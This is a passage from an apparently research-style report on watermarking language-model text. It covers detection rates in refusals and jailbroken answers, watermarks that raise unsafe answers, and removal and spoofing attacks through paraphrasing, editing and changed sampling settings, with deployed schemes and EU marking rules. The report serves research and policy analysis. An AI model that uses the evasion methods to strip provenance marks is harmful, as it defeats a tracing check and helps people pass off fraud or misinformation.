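Other refusals are longer. Li, Wang and colleagues distinguish bare refusals from several fuller kinds, including replies that decline the request but provide a safe alternative, such as general information. The alternative is ordinary prose and may carry a watermark just as well as any other answer.

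The opening of a refusal is usually close to forced. *SDialog* (2025), a paper on software for building and studying chat agents, reports that Llama-3 8B gives "I" an average first-token probability of 0.95 on harmful requests, so the model was nearly certain of "I" for most of them. On harmless requests, the top token is "Here", with an average of 0.26. This is weaker evidence that harmless requests leave the first token free, because a model that was certain of "Here" for a quarter of them and certain of other words for the rest would have about the same average.

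*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports a similar pattern in replies to questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Llama-3.1-8B starts the large majority of its refusals with "I", but almost none of its other answers, which most often start with "The" (31%) or "To" (28%).

The model has more choice a word or two later. *From Threat to Tool* (2025) lists the most common openings in replies to 2,000 harmful prompts. For Llama-3.1, the top ten all start with "I can't" and account for 1,119 replies. The next word is "accommodate" in 249 of them, "fulfill" in 246, "provide" in 181, "support" in 180, "help" in 161, and "do" or "assist" in the rest. The choice of verb across these replies has an entropy of 2.6 bits, more than the weather step. But some of that variety may come from differences between prompts, so the entropy for any single prompt could be much lower.

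Stock openings also make it less useful to pool refusals, because a detector that counts repeated sequences only once gains nothing from further copies.

### Entropy after the opening

Direct measurements suggest that long refusals have lower entropy than other prose, even after the first few tokens. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that safety training changes a model's probabilities mainly over those first tokens, which might have left the rest of a refusal with about as much entropy as other prose.

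Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, tested four small models on 1,000 jailbreak attempts and averaged the entropy over all the tokens of each reply. Refusals had low entropy throughout, while harmful answers had higher and more variable entropy. The table shows the averages. Its last two columns use the bound for the Gumbel scheme to give the length by which the average score is sure to be four standard deviations above chance. This assumes that the entropies are in nats and that every text has the average entropy.

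| Model | Entropy per token, refusals | Entropy per token, harmful answers | Tokens needed, refusals | Tokens needed, harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 1.161 | 169 | 29 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.668 | 1.158 | 86 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.911 | 1.413 | 46 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.651 | 1.016 | 91 | 37 |

These figures suggest that watermarks can be detected fairly well in jailbroken answers. The harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B had about as much entropy per token as the weather step. Its refusals had less than half as much, though still far more than the Berlin step. A refusal can be 169 tokens long, but a one-sentence stock reply is much too short for detection.

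Shen and colleagues tried to make models refuse more reliably by using a training signal that rewards low-entropy replies. They did not test a watermark, but a provider that adopted their method would probably make its refusals even harder to watermark.

The comparison is also limited because the refusals and the harmful answers came from different attempts, so the prompts may account for part of the gap. An unusual prompt can raise the entropy of every word in an answer, including harmless ones. Despite their different averages, the two groups overlap a lot, especially for Llama-3.2-3B. And a harmful answer that consists mostly of exact facts or working code should have about the same entropy as other facts or code, whatever the average for harmful answers.

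Bahri and Wieting (2025), in *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models*, measured how detection accuracy varies with the entropy of chat replies. They estimated the entropy of the replies to each of several thousand ordinary prompts, sorted the prompts into fifths by entropy, and ran the detectors on the first 100 tokens of each reply. Accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for the lowest-entropy fifth than for the highest. They chose thresholds that maximised accuracy on equal numbers of watermarked and unwatermarked texts, so the gap could be quite different at a strict false positive rate.

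Adding a trained classifier raised accuracy on the lowest fifth from 75% to over 95%. This could help with refusals too, although the classifier has no guaranteed false positive rate.

### Detection on safety questions

An older study, *Learning to Watermark LLM-generated Text via Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Yao and Liu, 2024), comes closest to measuring detection on refusals. It tested OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B on continuing news articles and answering questions from a safety dataset. It reports the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen watermarked text scores higher than a randomly chosen human-written one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

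| Method | OPT-1.3B, news | OPT-1.3B, safety questions | Llama-2-7B, news | Llama-2-7B, safety questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 0.970 | 0.793 | 0.951 | 0.861 |
| Trained watermark | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.995 |
| Trained detector, no watermark | 0.982 | 0.990 | 0.996 | 0.986 |

The green-list watermark was much harder to detect in answers to safety questions than in news. To catch 90% of OPT-1.3B's watermarked safety answers, the detector also had to flag 52% of the human answers, compared with 5% for news. For Llama-2-7B, the figures were 46% and 13%.

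Low entropy in refusals is only one possible cause. The news texts came from the original models, while the answers came from versions given further training, including safety training. The answers may also have differed in length from the news texts. Xu and colleagues did not separate refusals from answers that complied, so the AUC is for both kinds combined.

The paper's own method alternates between training a detector to tell the language model's text from human text and training the model, by reinforcement learning, to write text that the detector recognises. The results are nearly perfect, but a detector of the same type did almost as well when the model had no watermark (last row of the table). That detector had learned the difference in style between the model's answers and the human ones. This difference probably explains most of the method's results, and it may not hold for another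 model or dataset.

*Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (Verma, Phan and Trivedi, 2025) reports better results for sampling watermarks on newer models. The experiments used 1,024 prompts from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset that includes ordinary and harmful requests. With Llama-3.1-8B, the detection rate was 93.5% for the green list and 97.5% for the Gumbel scheme, both at a false positive rate of 5.9%. These figures also combine refusals with other replies, and the false positive rate is about 2,000 times the usual rate for a z-score of 4.

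### A watermark for harmful text only

A detection rate specifically for jailbroken text appears in an appendix to Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*. Their watermark is in the model's weights and is meant to appear only on a chosen subject. The training works as follows:

1. The researchers make a copy of the model and leave it unchanged.
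2. On texts about the chosen subject, they calculate the probabilities that the copy would have after a green-list boost, and train the model to match them.
3. On other texts, they train the model to match the copy's ordinary probabilities.

After this training, the model favours green tokens on the chosen subject even with ordinary sampling software. The method is meant for open models, whose users control the sampler.

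For the harmful-text experiment, Gloaguen and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on harmful answers, with a quarter of the vocabulary green and a boost of δ = 4. They then used a known jailbreak to get 200-token answers to 300 harmful queries. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector flagged 50% of these answers and under 1% of the model's answers to general instructions, so the watermark was almost entirely confined to harmful text.

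The 50% figure is not an estimate for an ordinary sampling watermark, because a sampler applies its rule exactly at every step, while this model had to learn an approximation of the rule and when to use it. When a text was missed, the model may have imitated the boost poorly or not treated the text as harmful. An answer that turned into a refusal partway through would also count as a miss.

Some arithmetic suggests that imperfect learning was a large part of the problem. At a 1% false positive rate, a 200-token answer needs about 32% green tokens to be detected, compared with 25% expected by chance, and half the answers had fewer than 32%. A sampler using the same boost would average about 32% even if every token were as predictable as the one in the Berlin step. Shen and colleagues measured far more entropy than that in harmful answers from two other Llama models, so an ordinary sampling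 watermark with this strong boost would probably have done much better.

Another experiment in the same appendix shows that the small model could learn the rule under easier conditions. Gloaguen and colleagues trained it to watermark any text that followed a special token. The detector flagged over 95% of 200-token news continuations at a false positive rate of 1%. The difference between 95% and 50% could come from the entropy of the text, the training data, or how hard the subject is for the model to recognise.

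The main part of the paper is about identifying a copied model behind somebody else's service. The original model's owner can send that service 1,000 queries and pool the replies, which makes even a weak signal detectable. An investigator with only one harmful text can't do this.

Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025), in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, train a model to flag its own harmful output. They add a token to the vocabulary and teach the model to give it a higher probability during a harmful answer, with little change to the rest of the text. The provider's software stops or filters the reply if that probability passes a threshold, which was 0.001 or 0.01 depending on the model.

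Xhonneux and colleagues tested three small models on 159 harmful and 159 harmless prompts. Nearly every harmful prompt led to a refusal or a flag under the two kinds of attack they considered realistic. Stronger attacks that need access to the model's internals defeated the method on some models.

The provider removes the token before the user sees the reply, so the flag cannot prove where a released text came from. The flag could still help an investigation if the provider keeps a record of flagged replies, but searching those records would not require a watermark.

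### Whether a watermark changes how often a model refuses

Tu and colleagues noticed that a strong green-list watermark could make a model answer questions it would otherwise decline. Verma and colleagues then studied this effect systematically. They tested four models of up to 8 billion parameters, three larger models of up to 27 billion, and a series of Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. They ran each model without a watermark, with a green-list watermark, and with the Gumbel scheme.

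They used 3,819 harmful prompts to count unsafe answers. To count over-refusals, they used 680 harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as "How to kill a Python process." The effects differed between models:

- Phi-3-Mini became more cautious. Its over-refusals increased by 14.2% with the green list and 43.5% with the Gumbel scheme, and its unsafe answers fell.
- Qwen2-7B became less cautious. Over-refusals fell by 7.0% and 9.1%, while unsafe answers rose by 1.2% and 3.9%.
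- Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B gave more unsafe answers, with almost no change in over-refusals.

Larger models were not consistently less affected by watermarking. Mistral-Small-24B and Gemma-27B gave more unsafe answers under both the green-list and Gumbel schemes, while Qwen2.5-14B became too cautious under the green list. In the Qwen2.5 series, larger models were less sensitive to the green list but more sensitive to the Gumbel scheme.

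Some of the smaller changes could be noise. If 10% of a model's answers to the harmful prompts are unsafe, two runs without any watermark will typically differ by about 26 unsafe answers. A change of 1.2% of the prompts is only 46 answers. The effect on Phi-3-Mini is much too large to be noise.

Verma and colleagues point out that the green list is chosen without regard to meaning, so a word the model needs for a refusal may be red. The first word matters most because it often decides whether the reply will be a refusal. Suppose a model gives "I" a probability of 0.95 and a single alternative 0.05. With a quarter of the vocabulary green and δ = 2, as in the paper's examples, the alternative's probability rises to 0.085 when averaged over all colourings. On a harmless request, where refusal is the unlikely option, the same effect can make a refusal more likely.

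The Gumbel scheme preserves the average probabilities, so its effect on Phi-3-Mini is more surprising. Verma and colleagues attribute such effects to the limited randomness under a fixed key. Chat software may make this worse by putting the same markers before every reply. If the scheme hashes only those markers, it uses the same random numbers for the first word in every conversation.

For example, suppose the key gives "I" the number 0.30 and "Here" the number 0.95, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 respectively. The Gumbel rule then compares 0.28 with 0.36 and picks "Here", and it will do so for every request with those probabilities. Another key could favour "I" every time. Repeating the test with many keys would show how much of the measured effect came from the choice of key.

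Verma and colleagues propose best-of-N sampling as a remedy. The software generates several watermarked replies, and a separate reward model, trained on human preferences, picks the best one. With two to four replies, safety, truthfulness and over-refusal rates were usually at least as good as without a watermark. Choosing the most fluent reply instead did not work reliably, because an unsafe answer can be just as fluent as a refusal.

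Best-of-N needs replies that differ, but the Gumbel rule gives the same reply every time. Verma and colleagues therefore add a second random draw, so the scheme is no longer distortion-free. When there are two possible tokens, one that should appear 90% of the time appears about 82% of the time. Detection hardly changed when the reward model chose between two replies. For Llama-3.1-8B, the detection rate went from 93.5% to 93.6% with the green list and from 97.5% to 96.7% with the modified Gumbel scheme.

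Choosing the better of two unwatermarked replies would probably improve safety too, so the improvement does not show that best-of-N removes the watermark's effect. A fair comparison would use best-of-N on both watermarked and unwatermarked models. Providers also have to pay for the extra replies. For tracing misuse, the main concern is a watermark that makes a model give more harmful answers, because it adds to the misuse it is supposed to trace.

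### The missing experiment

None of these studies reports separate detection rates for an ordinary sampling watermark in refusals and in jailbroken answers. The entropy measurements are of unwatermarked text, the detection rates on safety questions combine both kinds of reply, and the only rate for jailbroken text is for a watermark that a small model was trained to produce.

A fairly simple experiment would fill the gap by comparing harmless answers, refusals and jailbroken answers from one model, with the same watermark setting and keys throughout.

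1. Collect prompts from public test sets, with harmless requests on similar subjects to the harmful ones. Where possible, include a refusal and a harmful answer to the same request.
2. Sort the replies by what they do. Li, Wang and colleagues found that models complied fully or partly with 21% of harmful requests, so labelling every reply to a harmful request as a refusal would misplace about a fifth of them. Partial answers and refusals with a safe alternative need their own groups.
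3. Record the natural length of each reply, then compare the groups at matched lengths, such as the first 25, 50, 100 and 200 tokens.
4. Estimate the entropy from unwatermarked replies to the same prompts, and report its whole distribution as well as the average.
5. Report the detection rate for each group at false positive rates of 1% and 3 in 100,000, using the same detector and counting repeated sequences only once.

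Much of the method can come from existing work. Bahri and Wieting estimated entropy from four unwatermarked replies per prompt, and *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) measures the entropy of the first token over 250 prompts per dataset. However, Bahri and Wieting also prevented the model from stopping before 250 tokens, which would not suit refusals. A model that has finished a one-sentence refusal would have to continue with something else, and the detector would be scoring that instead. Cutting longer replies short to match lengths avoids this, although few refusals may reach 200 tokens.

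The test should cover many keys because so many refusals share the same phrases. A phrase that happens to be mostly green under one key could cause false alarms on other models' refusals, as common idioms can in code. The researchers should therefore also run the detector on unwatermarked replies of each kind, from the same model and from others. About 390 replies per group would be enough to distinguish a 50% detection rate from a 60% rate by the usual statistical standards, though repeated phrases would raise that number.

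Running every experiment at temperatures of 1 and 0.7 would show whether the results apply to common settings. Detectors that weight tokens by entropy should also be tested without the prompt. The researchers could publish the lengths, entropies and detection rates without releasing any harmful text.

If only entropy and length affect detection, the three groups should have about the same detection rate once both are matched. A provider could then estimate the rate for jailbroken answers from harmless text with similar entropy. If a gap remained, the next step would be to check how the entropy is spread within each reply.

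## Tests with edited and forged text

People often change a model's text before passing it on, and every change can remove some of the evidence for the watermark. If the green list depends on the previous token, replacing one token randomises the colour of that token and the next. Long, open prose can lose a lot of evidence and still be detected, but a text with few free tokens starts close to the detection threshold, so a small loss can take it below.

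### Why editing hurts low-entropy text more

In Lu and colleagues' calculation for a 200-token low-entropy text, SWEET's detector counts about 24 tokens. On average, 17.5 of these are green, compared with 12 expected by chance. This gives a weak starting z-score, averaging 2.2, only just above the lenient threshold of 2.

Suppose an editor then replaces a tenth of the tokens at random. A token is still evidence of the watermark only if neither it nor the token before it was replaced, which happens 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). The average score falls to 1.8, and the detection rate falls from 58% to 40%. The table shows the same calculation for news text, using the average green count that Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured.

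| Tokens replaced | Low-entropy text: average score | Low-entropy text: detection rate | News text: average score | News text: detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 58% | 8.4 | nearly 100% |
| 10% | 1.8 | 40% | 6.8 | nearly 100% |
| 30% | 1.1 | 17% | 4.1 | 99% |

Both kinds of text lose the same fraction of their signal, but the news text starts with much more than detection needs. The news columns treat every text as average, so detection on real news would be somewhat worse. Real edits may well weaken the watermark in low-entropy text more than random edits do. Forced tokens seldom have acceptable substitutes, so rewording tends to change the free tokens, which carry the signal.

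### Translation, renaming and rewording

Lu and colleagues also tested a real edit by translating watermarked news from English into French and back. At a false positive rate of 1%, the green-list detection rate fell from 98.5% to 89.4%. Entropy weighting, which had greatly improved detection in code, raised the rate after translation only to 90.0%. They did not edit their code samples, but the detector without entropy weighting had already missed most of them, so low entropy and short length reduced detection far more than translation did.

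Gu and colleagues renamed some of the variables in watermarked HumanEval programs. The AUC fell from 0.94 to around 0.90 for Invisible Entropy and EWD, and to below 0.80 for SWEET. SWEET's larger loss fits Lee and colleagues' finding that names make up much of what it marks, but Invisible Entropy also marks only uncertain tokens and lost much less. The reported value for the plain green list fell from 0.90 to below 0.20. This is probably a mistake or a measure of something else, because completely erasing a watermark should leave an AUC of about 0.5.

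Some newer designs aim to survive rewording. SafeSeal, the synonym-swapping scheme of Dang and colleagues, had a detection rate of 98.2% on prose continuations by Llama-2. The rate fell to 92.2% after word substitution, 71.1% after paraphrasing and 19.2% after a stronger rewrite. Rival schemes' rates after the same edits were 4–50%, 3–13% and 0–8%. Human raters preferred 52% of the unedited SafeSeal outputs for preserving the meaning, but only 8–26% of the edited ones, so the edits that removed the watermark also damaged the text. These figures are hard to compare with Lu and colleagues' because SafeSeal's detector is a trained classifier.

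Cai, Ding and Tao (2025), in *Entropy-Guided Watermarking for LLMs*, propose a scheme that, like that of Christ and colleagues, starts marking the text only after enough entropy has built up, but uses a different detector. On web text continued by a one-billion-parameter Llama model, its AUC after paraphrasing was 0.91, while that of the earlier scheme fell from 0.98 to 0.35. An AUC of 0.35 is again well below 0.5, so something other than lost signal must have contributed. Paraphrasing was the most damaging of the three edits they tried. It roughly quadrupled the sum of the two error rates, while translation a little more than doubled it. The robustness does not extend to short or predictable answers, because they never reach the entropy threshold.

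### Watermarked passages in human text

A user can also paste a model's answer into a longer document. Sander and colleagues inserted 400-token answers watermarked with TextSeal into unwatermarked Wikipedia text. Once the document exceeded about 4,000 tokens, a test on the whole document no longer gave a p-value below 0.01.

TextSeal can also score many overlapping windows and find those with the strongest evidence of a watermark, correcting for the number of windows it tries. In a 12,000-token document where the answer made up 3.3% of the text, this search still gave a p-value below 1 in 10,000. In 8,000-token documents, it also found answers split into two or three pieces. Five pieces of 80 tokens each were too short to be detected after the correction.

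The researchers chose sampling settings that strengthen the watermark, so these results are for a favourable case. Their analysis also shows what happens at lower entropy. Ignoring constants, a single passage of w tokens in a document of n tokens can be found when

w(μ − 1)² > log₁₀ n,

where μ is the average Gumbel score per token, which is 1 in unwatermarked text. In a 100,000-token document, the passage must have about 125 tokens if μ is 1.2, and 500 if μ is 1.1. At the Berlin step's 1.05, it must have 2,000.

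### The impossibility argument

All of these tests use particular edits, and a watermark that survives them could still fail against others. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved that if two assumptions hold, an attacker can remove any watermark without lowering the quality of the text. The attacker does not need to know the key or which scheme was used, and can work with much weaker models than the watermarked one.

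The first assumption is that the attacker can judge quality, meaning how well a text answers the original prompt. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that preserve quality reasonably often, and that a manageable number of these changes can turn any good answer into any other.

Under these assumptions, an attacker who keeps making changes and rejects any that lower the quality will eventually reach a text that no longer depends on the original or, therefore, on the key. The detector will flag this text no more often than it flags unwatermarked text, which is rarely if its false positive rate is low. The final text can differ in meaning from the original, since a student who wants to cheat, for example, only needs another essay that would get the same grade.

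Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on news text from Llama-2-7B. The average z-score for the green list fell from 6.2 to 1.6, and the scores for two other watermarks also fell below the usual level of significance. GPT-4, used as a judge, rated the original texts only slightly better.

Low entropy undermines the second assumption. If a prompt has only one correct answer in a fixed format, any change to that answer lowers its quality, so the theorem does not apply. Zhang and colleagues point out that watermarking is also impossible in that case.

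Working code lies between these extremes. It probably makes the first assumption easier to satisfy, because an attacker can run the program to check that it still works. It probably makes the second harder to satisfy, because most random changes will break the program. But an attacker may need only a few changes if the score starts near the threshold.

Zhang and colleagues also imagine a user who adds conditions to a request until only one good answer is left, which removes the entropy before the model writes anything. Models in 2023 could not follow such conditions reliably, but the researchers expected better models to increase the attacker's advantage.

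### Whether the assumptions hold in practice

In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested both assumptions on prose by Llama-3.1-70B with three different watermarks. The best automatic judge of quality scored only 77% on a standard accuracy measure (F1) against human judgements. To test the second assumption, they made up to 1,000 successive edits to a text and asked language models which of two originals it came from. Stronger models took over the hard cases, and the answers were right in all 4,555 tests, so the edited texts had not become independent of their starting points.

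On average, the edits removed the watermark from 26.1% of texts, or 10.5% when counting only texts that human reviewers judged at least as good as the original. For the combination of watermark and edit type with the highest removal rate, the figures were 75% and 49%. A scheme that mainly marks tokens the model is uncertain about held up best, losing its watermark in about 10% of cases without the quality requirement. But its text was often poor even before editing, and one sample had over 250 grammatical errors.

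These results show that the attack is harder than the theorem suggests, but they do not refute the theorem. Its two assumptions are sufficient but not necessary for removing a watermark. In the 75% case, most of the watermarks disappeared even though the models could still identify every original. Harel-Canada and colleagues also counted a watermark as removed only if the score fell to a level that about 2% of unwatermarked texts exceed. With a stricter detection threshold, more of the edited texts would have escaped detection.

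The texts also had high entropy. The prompts came in ten levels of detail, but even the most detailed asked for a 500-word story, essay or news article. Code and short factual answers would carry much less watermark signal even before editing.

Zhang and colleagues still see uses for weak watermarks. Their theorem rules out only strong ones, which would resist any attacker with limited computing power. A weak watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes, or at the very least copying and pasting. It can keep generated text out of training data, make cheating and misinformation more expensive or inconvenient, and trace unaltered text. Boaz Barak, a co-author, also defends weak watermarks in a talk, *The Impossibility of (Strong) Watermarking*.

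This is a good reply for essays, since many students will hand in what the model wrote with few changes. It is less convincing for low-entropy text, where the detector misses many outputs even when users change nothing.

### Forged and misattributed watermarks

A watermark that survives editing also survives edits that change the meaning. Adding "not" or changing a name can turn a true statement into a false accusation. In a 200-token news text with an average score of 8.4, replacing one token lowers the score by less than 0.1. The detector would still attribute the text to the model with high confidence, even though someone else added the accusation.

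High robustness therefore has both a benefit and a drawback. SafeSeal's 92.2% detection rate after word substitution helps a provider trace its own text, but it also means that the provider's detector will usually flag a text after someone else has replaced some of its words.

*On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) considers watermarks that anyone can check with a public key. It defines such a watermark as unforgeable if an attacker without the secret key can almost never produce a text that passes the test, unless that text is an acceptable variation of one that the key holder watermarked. An edit that counts as an acceptable variation is therefore not a forgery, even if it reverses the meaning of the original.

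An attacker may also be able to imitate the watermark's pattern in new text, which is known as spoofing. *No free lunch in LLM watermarking* (Pang, 2024) reports that common design choices make watermarks vulnerable to both removal and spoofing. A low false positive rate doesn't protect against spoofing, because it applies only to text written independently of the watermark key, and a forger's text depends on the key through the watermarked outputs the forger has studied.

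Low entropy can lead to misattribution even without forgery. Suppose a document contains 200 tokens of explanation, all as free as the weather step, and 50 tokens of malicious code, all as forced as the Berlin step. The average green-list score is 7.1 if the model wrote everything and 7.0 if a person added the code. The detector cannot tell these cases apart because almost all the evidence comes from the harmless explanation.

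Searching for watermarked passages would not solve this. TextSeal could test the code separately, since its smallest window is 50 tokens by default, but the score would be close to chance no matter who wrote the code. To find out who did, an investigator would need other evidence, such as the provider's record of the original reply.

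## Deployed watermarks and the European marking rules

Google added a text watermark to its Gemini chatbot in 2024. Anthropic added one to Claude in 2026 to comply with a new European Union law. Both companies have described publicly how their watermarks work and published evidence that the watermarks do not harm the text. They have published much less about how often a detector finds the watermark.

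### Google's tests of SynthID-Text

Google DeepMind announced its text watermark in *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024). It released the watermark as open-source software that October, according to Axios's *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024). To test detection, Dathathri and colleagues had three small instruction-trained models (Mistral 7B and two sizes of Google's Gemma) answer questions from ELI5, a collection of requests for simple explanations.

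The main comparison used Gemma 7B at a temperature of 0.7 and a false positive rate of 1%. For texts of the same length, SynthID-Text had a higher detection rate than the Gumbel scheme. Its advantage was larger at lower temperatures and smaller at higher entropy. Both schemes lose signal as entropy falls, so SynthID-Text can beat the Gumbel scheme at a low temperature and still miss many texts.

ELI5 questions suit a watermark because a model can explain something like why the sky is blue in many ways. These tests varied the model, temperature and length but always asked for the same kind of explanation, so they provide little evidence about detection in code, short facts, refusals or harmful text.

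Dathathri and colleagues also describe a detector that can abstain when a score is inconclusive. It abstains as often as needed to reach a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% on the remaining texts. Those rates exclude the abstentions, so they can overstate the detector's overall performance. If it abstained on 300 of 1,000 watermarked texts and flagged 95% of the other 700, it would find 665, or about two thirds of the total. Low-entropy texts would probably account for many of the abstentions, because their scores are closest to those of unwatermarked text.

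The distorting version of SynthID-Text, which gives up some text quality for a stronger signal, was substantially easier to detect than the green list in 200-token answers when both reduced quality by the same amount. This result does not apply to Gemini, which uses the non-distorting version.

The watermark adds little computing time. Gemma 7B took 15.53 milliseconds per token without it and 15.62 with it, an increase of 0.57%. Dathathri and colleagues offer two versions for use with speculative decoding, which speeds up generation. One keeps the full signal but may slow the model down, and the other keeps the speed but may weaken the signal. Sander and colleagues found that the loss of signal can be large. A detection rate measured without speculative decoding may therefore be too high for a service that uses the fast version.

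### The Gemini trial

Before adopting the watermark, Google tested it on live Gemini traffic. It sent a random share of queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one. Over about 20 million responses, the rates at which users gave a thumbs-up differed by 0.01%, and the thumbs-down rates differed by 0.02%. Both differences favoured the watermarked model but were well within statistical noise.

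In a smaller study, human raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers that Gemma 7B gave to 3,000 ELI5 questions. The ratings showed no significant difference between the two in grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

The Gemini trial is good evidence that ordinary users did not notice a loss of quality. Because it measured users' ratings and not how often the detector recognised the replies, it provides no evidence about detection in misuse cases. A watermark too weak to detect would have passed the same test.

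The average rating could also hide an effect on a rare kind of request. Suppose one rated reply in a thousand answers a harmful request, and the watermark turns 5% of those replies from good to bad. The overall thumbs-up rate would fall by 0.005 percentage points, less than the difference Google attributed to chance. The trial therefore cannot rule out the kind of effect on refusals that Verma and colleagues found in small models.

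### Claude's watermark

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text, but it gave no detection rates. It said the watermark is weak in code and factual text, and also in short samples and proofreading, which both leave few word choices for the watermark.

Anthropic writes that the watermark "isn't applied" where only one output is right, such as the "4" after "2 + 2 =". In the published version of SynthID-Text, the tournament still runs at such a step, but the same token wins under almost any key, so the practical result is the same. In a program, Anthropic expects the watermark to appear in arbitrary choices, such as the wording of comments, and to have a negligible effect on the code itself. That fits the experiments in which commented programs were easier to detect than uncommented ones. A user who deletes the comments may therefore remove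 much of the evidence of the watermark.

As of 3 December 2026, the support page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models with text watermarks, including older models that Anthropic added them to later. The watermarks cover Claude's apps, the programming tool Claude Code, the developer API, and access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They apply worldwide because Anthropic does not yet have a lasting way to limit them to Europe.

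Anthropic warns that the output of six of the 19 models may not reliably carry the watermark if the temperature, top-p or top-k setting differs from the default. The six are Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6. In a version of the page from before 10 November, Anthropic gave this warning only for Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic does not explain the warning, and lower entropy may be only part of the reason. According to Dathathri and colleagues, SynthID-Text works at any temperature above zero and with any top-k setting of at least 2. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.9 would weaken the first tournament layer's signal by about 3% at the weather step and 40% at the Berlin step, according to the formula from Chen and colleagues. Most of the evidence in ordinary prose comes from free tokens, so such a small change should have little effect there. But the warning covers any departure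 from the default, which suggests that the software for these models may handle other settings differently. Anthropic may also have worded the warning cautiously.

Whatever the cause, anyone who can change these settings could weaken the watermark on those six models without editing the text. The other 13 models have no such warning, but their watermark should also weaken if a user can lower the entropy of their output.

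The support page also lists reasons why Claude's text might have no detectable mark, including heavy editing, translation, very short passages and the setting changes on the six older models. The list omits code and factual text, although Anthropic's August article discusses both. An investigator who relied only on the list could give too much weight to a negative result on a long program.

### OpenAI and tests from outside

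According to Sander and colleagues, OpenAI's watermark is textGrain rather than a version of SynthID-Text. Detection rates for Claude or Gemini would therefore be a poor guide to those for ChatGPT, even on the same kind of text.

Before providers announced their watermarks, outsiders had to look for them by querying the models. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (ICLR 2025) found no strong evidence of a watermark in GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro. These models are now old, so the result is only of historical interest.

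### The legal duty to mark text

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. The duty also applies to providers based elsewhere if they offer their systems in the EU or if people use the output there, unless that use is incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised.

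The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the European Commission's web page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The Digital Omnibus, a regulation that amended the timetable, gave them the extra four months, as the law firm Freshfields explains in *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026).

The law sets no minimum detection rate. Providers' methods must be effective, accurate, hard to defeat and able to work with those of other providers, but only "as far as this is technically feasible". The law also allows for cost, the state of the art and the limits of each type of content. A detector that often misses low-entropy text is therefore not automatically unlawful. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) add that a provider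 need not use a method that nobody has yet developed.

The Commission's guidelines, dated 20 July 2026, explain what it thinks the law covers. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out how providers can comply. Signing the code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance. Anthropic said in August 2026 that the code had around 190 signatories.

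### The 200-token threshold

The Code of Practice usually requires both a watermark in the content and digitally signed metadata attached to the file. Free-form text, such as a chat reply or the words on a website, cannot carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough. Text in a container, such as a PDF or Word file, needs both. A signature in the metadata does not depend on entropy, so it works as well for a list of prime numbers as for an essay, but it is lost when someone copies the words into an email.

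Signatories must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. The Code exempts shorter text because it often cannot carry a watermark with even "a basic level of reliability". Bontcheva and colleagues expect the threshold to fall as methods improve.

The threshold depends only on length, although entropy matters just as much. In the simplified green-list case used earlier, where free tokens are green 75% of the time, a 200-token text reaches an average z-score of 4 only if about 57% of its tokens are free. If the detector can ignore the forced tokens, 32% is enough. Many of the programs and factual texts in the experiments probably fall well below both figures.

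Even for prose, detection is far from certain at this length. At the stricter of Chen and colleagues' two thresholds, SynthID-Text's detector missed 16–25% of web texts at 250 tokens. Bontcheva and colleagues acknowledge that watermarks in free-form text just above the length threshold may be less reliable than those in very long text, but signatories must still apply them.

The exemption for shorter text may change little about how providers generate that text. A sampling watermark is added one token at a time, before the length of the reply is known, so the simplest approach is to mark every reply from the start, as Anthropic appears to do. The exemption has more effect on what a provider must prove, because nobody can hold the provider to a detection rate for 100-token messages.

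This leaves a gap in the cases the law is meant to address. The Commission names the risk of fraud as one reason for the transparency rules, and many fraudulent emails and social media posts are shorter than 150 words. An investigator could pool several of them, but the Code does not require providers to offer a test for pooled texts.

### What the marking duty leaves out

In the first draft of the Code of Practice, which an Italian legal site posted as *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), the drafters asked for advice on feasible ways to mark software code. They also asked about very short texts, because marking these would reduce their quality.

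The Commission's guidelines later settled the question by excluding source code from the marking duty. Paragraph 68 excludes anything written in a programming, scripting, markup, query or configuration language that a computer is meant to process. The exclusion can extend to natural-language comments that are an integral part of the code. The paragraph also excludes very short outputs, such as single words, image captions and data labels, and messages that pass only between machines and that no person sees.

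Paragraph 63 deals with AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions such as opening web pages. Text that an agent produces for people to read needs a mark. The duty does not cover web requests, browser actions or intermediate steps such as the agent's chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

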